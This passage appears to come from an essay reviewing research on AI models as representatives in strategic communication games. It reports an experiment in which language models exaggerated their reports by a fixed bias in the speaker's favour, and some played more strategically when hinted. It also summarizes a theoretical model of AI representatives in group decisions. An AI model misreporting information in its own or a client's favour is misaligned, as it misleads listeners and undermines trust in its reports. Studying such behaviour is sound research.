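Without further hints, the models reported θ + b, the true value plus the bias, rather than the exact truth or an interval. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5 percent of reports were within 0.002 of θ + b. Many people exaggerate in the same one-step way, and a listener who knows about it can work out θ exactly. On a scale where 1 means full information, the messages scored 0.82 at a bias of 0.12, compared with 0.18 in the most informative equilibrium. Telling the models to maximize their payoff or to be honest made almost no difference.

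The exaggeration did not help the speaker, because the listener was a statistical program that had learned from past messages and true states to subtract the bias. This would be much harder for a shared assistant, which never learns people's true ideals and so has nothing to check their messages against.

Some models played more strategically when the researchers told them how many intervals the best equilibrium has. Gemini 3.5 Flash then named a correct interval in 84 to 99 percent of its messages, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65 to 80 percent. The four models without extended reasoning almost never did. Following the hint usually raised the speaker's loss, because this listener could already decode exaggerated reports. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a model would do for a client if vagueness helped that client.

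It also does not show how models would report the wishes of several people who compete for influence, because the incentive would then be to exaggerate how far those wishes are from the middle instead of adding a fixed bias.

*Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Chen, Huang and Luo, 2025) studies a situation much closer to this one, but with a theoretical model and no human subjects. Two people each have an AI representative and decide how much to tell it about themselves. Each representative starts with a guess about what people in general want and moves closer to its client's true preference as the client reveals more, but revealing more takes more effort. The group's decision is the average of what the two representatives express.

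In this model, people tend to reveal more when they disagree. Suppose each representative starts at 0.5 and has moved halfway toward its client's ideal. Alice wants 0.8. If Bob also wants 0.8, the group's setting is 0.65, which is 0.15 below her ideal. If Bob wants 0.2, the setting is 0.5, which is 0.3 below it. Alice's benefit from revealing a little more is proportional to this gap, so it is twice as large when Bob disagrees. When they agree, each can save effort by relying on the other.

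Cheap-talk theory makes the opposite prediction because it allows people to lie. In Chen, Huang and Luo's model, Alice can withhold information but cannot misreport it, so she can raise the setting only by revealing more of the truth. If she could tell her representative that she wanted 1, she would have the same incentive to exaggerate as a flatmate who reports directly to a naive assistant. The model's prediction is therefore most relevant to representatives that learn from hard-to-fake records, such as years of thermostat use.
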